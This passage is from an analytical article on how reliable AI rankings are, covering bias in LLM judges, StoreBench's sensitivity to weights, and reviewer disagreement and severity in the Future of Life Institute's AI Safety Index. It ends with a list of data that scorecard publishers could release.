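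The judge may also have been biased towards GPT-5, because it was GPT-4o, a model from the same company. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GPT-4 favoured models from its own family by 0.411 in log-odds when it compared pairs of answers, which would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 60%. This estimate needs confirmation, because the paper gives no confidence interval and its corrected ranking moves the related models up, when removing favouritism should move them down. But GPT-5 leads Claude by only 0.015, so even a small bias could account for the lead. Changing the weights can't reveal such a bias, and running more conversations with the same judge would make the score more precise without removing the bias.

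*StoreBench*, which had AI agents run an online shop, shows how much else can change a ranking. Its score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to turning up for every shift. The researchers tried two other sets of weights. They also ran the agents for a full simulated year, using different software to connect the models to the shop:

| Model | Published weights | More weight on reliability | Business results only | Full year |
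|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Changing the weights reversed the order of one of the 21 pairs of models, while the longer task with different software reversed five. The top four in the full-year test are within 0.01 of each other, so their order may be due to chance. But Muse Spark rose from last place by a clear margin, scoring 0.862 against 0.783 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.496 for Gemini.

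Which attempts the researchers counted also affected the ranking. Human experts averaged 0.708, just above DeepSeek's 0.700. In three of the 33 test cases, that average uses a later attempt instead of an earlier one. With the earliest completed attempt in every case, the experts would have averaged 0.656 and come third, behind DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8.

### Silent companies and strict reviewers

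Places in the AI Safety Index are also uncertain because people assign its grades using whatever evidence is available. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five of the nine companies answered its survey. Those five took the top five places, and the four that didn't answer (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four.

Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. But answering also helps a company's grade directly, because it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. It also gives reviewers evidence they may not find elsewhere, especially on whistleblowing, which 16 of the questions cover. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Answering doesn't guarantee a good grade, though, since Z.ai answered and still got an F for governance.

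When two companies have close scores, whether each answered the survey could be enough to determine which ranks higher. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, answering would raise a company's overall score by up to 0.07 points (4.3/60). Z.ai, which answered, leads Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, by 0.01 points.

**Disagreement between reviewers.** The institute publishes only averages and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate rank ranges. We can only estimate how certain the ranking would be under different assumptions about how much reviewers disagree. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their independent judgements of a company typically differ from the average by 0.5 points. The gap between two companies' overall scores would have a standard error of about 0.14. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38) would be more than twice that, but OpenAI's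 lead over Google DeepMind (0.27) would not. If reviewers typically differed from the average by a full point, Google DeepMind and Meta would be the only neighbours in the ranking more than two standard errors apart.

Some reviewers are stricter than others. If the same reviewers grade all nine companies in a domain, a strict one lowers every company's average but mostly doesn't change their order. However, a strict reviewer may give several companies an F, which hides the differences between them. A reviewer who uses grades from A to F also has more influence on the order than one who stays between C- and C+.

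Reviewers' strictness matters more when we compare domains, because different people graded them. Companies may really be doing worst in existential safety, or its reviewers may be stricter than the others. If they are stricter, that would affect a ranking of companies by their worst domain.

### Adjusting grades for severity

Katoch and colleagues recommend a method from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how strict each judge is. They apply it to AI judges, but it works for people too. For any two neighbouring grades, such as B- and C+, the model assumes that

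log-odds of the higher grade = θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is the company's quality, δ the difficulty of the domain, α the reviewer's severity, and τ a threshold for that particular step. Each step has its own threshold, so the model doesn't assume that grades are equally spaced.

Suppose that θ − δ − τ is 0.5 for some company and step. A lenient reviewer with a severity of −1 then has log-odds of 1.5 and chooses the higher of the two grades 82% of the time. A strict reviewer with a severity of 1 has log-odds of −0.5 and chooses it 38% of the time. A plain average would therefore underrate the company if only the strict reviewer had graded it.

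The model estimates each reviewer's severity from companies that several reviewers have graded. If one reviewer grades the same companies lower than the others do, the model counts the difference as that reviewer's severity. Without any overlap, there would be no way to distinguish a strict reviewer from a weak set of companies.

When Katoch and colleagues adjusted rankings of AI models for several kinds of bias in the judge, about one pair of models in ten switched order.

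Applied to the AI Safety Index, the model would assume that a reviewer is equally strict with every company, so it wouldn't correct for someone who is harder on xAI than on Google DeepMind. It would also assume that a single quality underlies a company's grades in every domain, which is doubtful for domains as different as watermarking and whistleblowing. Fitting each domain separately would avoid that second assumption but leave at most 63 grades per domain (seven reviewers and nine companies), too few to estimate 12 thresholds well. The institute would probably have to merge neighbouring grades first.

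### Did OpenAI get worse?

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in the Summer 2026 edition. These are the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the latest edition:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
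| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, just enough to drop it to the lower letter grade. If four reviewers grade each domain, lowering two or three of OpenAI's 24 grades by one step would reduce its score by that much.

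Two of the eight reviewers also left the panel and one joined, so a slightly stricter panel could account for the whole change. Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in the second, which we would expect if grading became stricter, but also if the industry got worse. In risk assessment, OpenAI's grade fell from B to C+ even though it took the lead in that domain.

The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on safety incidents and military work. These additions alone can't explain the fall in OpenAI's overall grade, because its grade in that domain rose from C- to C. But reviewers give one letter for the whole domain, so nobody can recalculate the domain grade without the new indicators. OpenAI's overall drop from C+ to C is therefore no evidence that its conduct got worse.

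xAI's fall of 0.52 is too large to dismiss like this, but its cause is still unclear. xAI failed to submit the survey for the first time, and its letter grades fell most in governance (from D to F) and information sharing (from C to D), the two domains where the survey matters most. Its practices may have got worse, or reviewers may have had less evidence of them.

Places in the middle of the table are even less informative. In December, only 0.15 points separated fourth place from seventh. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between the first two editions, but it stayed in seventh place. Its score then fell by more than half, and it dropped one place to eighth.

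The institute could make editions easier to compare by asking the six reviewers who served on both panels to regrade some of the December evidence alongside the new evidence. If they grade the old evidence lower than before, their standards have risen. The auditors of the Global Innovation Index tell readers to consider the rank ranges before concluding that an economy has risen or fallen.

### What a scorecard must publish

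Outsiders can check an order only if they can recalculate it:

| To check | The publisher should release |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Unrounded results for each domain, with confidence intervals and the number of tests |
| Bias and disagreement among judges | Every grade, with a code for the reviewer or the name of the AI judge |
| Missing evidence | Which results are missing, why, and how the score treats them |
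| Choices of method | Results before normalisation, the formula, the weights, the grade points and the rounding rule |
| Changes between editions | Which indicators, reviewers and model versions changed, and new grades for some of the old evidence |

With this information, readers could calculate rank ranges, and also break-even weights and the effect of drawing new samples of test questions.

Some publishers release part of the data needed to check a ranking. *StoreBench* gives each model's average on each of the three parts of its score, so anyone can calculate the ranking under other weights. Murali and colleagues released all 1,200 scored conversations, which would let others repeat the scoring with a different judge. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gave to reviewers and the companies' survey answers, but not the grades used to calculate the score.

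Confidentiality may help reviewers grade powerful companies frankly, and replacing their names with codes might not protect them, because the institute names all seven reviewers and their expertise suggests which domains they graded. Giving each reviewer a new code in every domain would hide them better, but outsiders could not then estimate how severely a reviewer grades across domains. The institute could instead publish how much reviewers disagreed about each company in each domain. Or it could give the grades to an independent auditor, as the developers of the Global Innovation Index do with their data, and publish only the resulting rank ranges.
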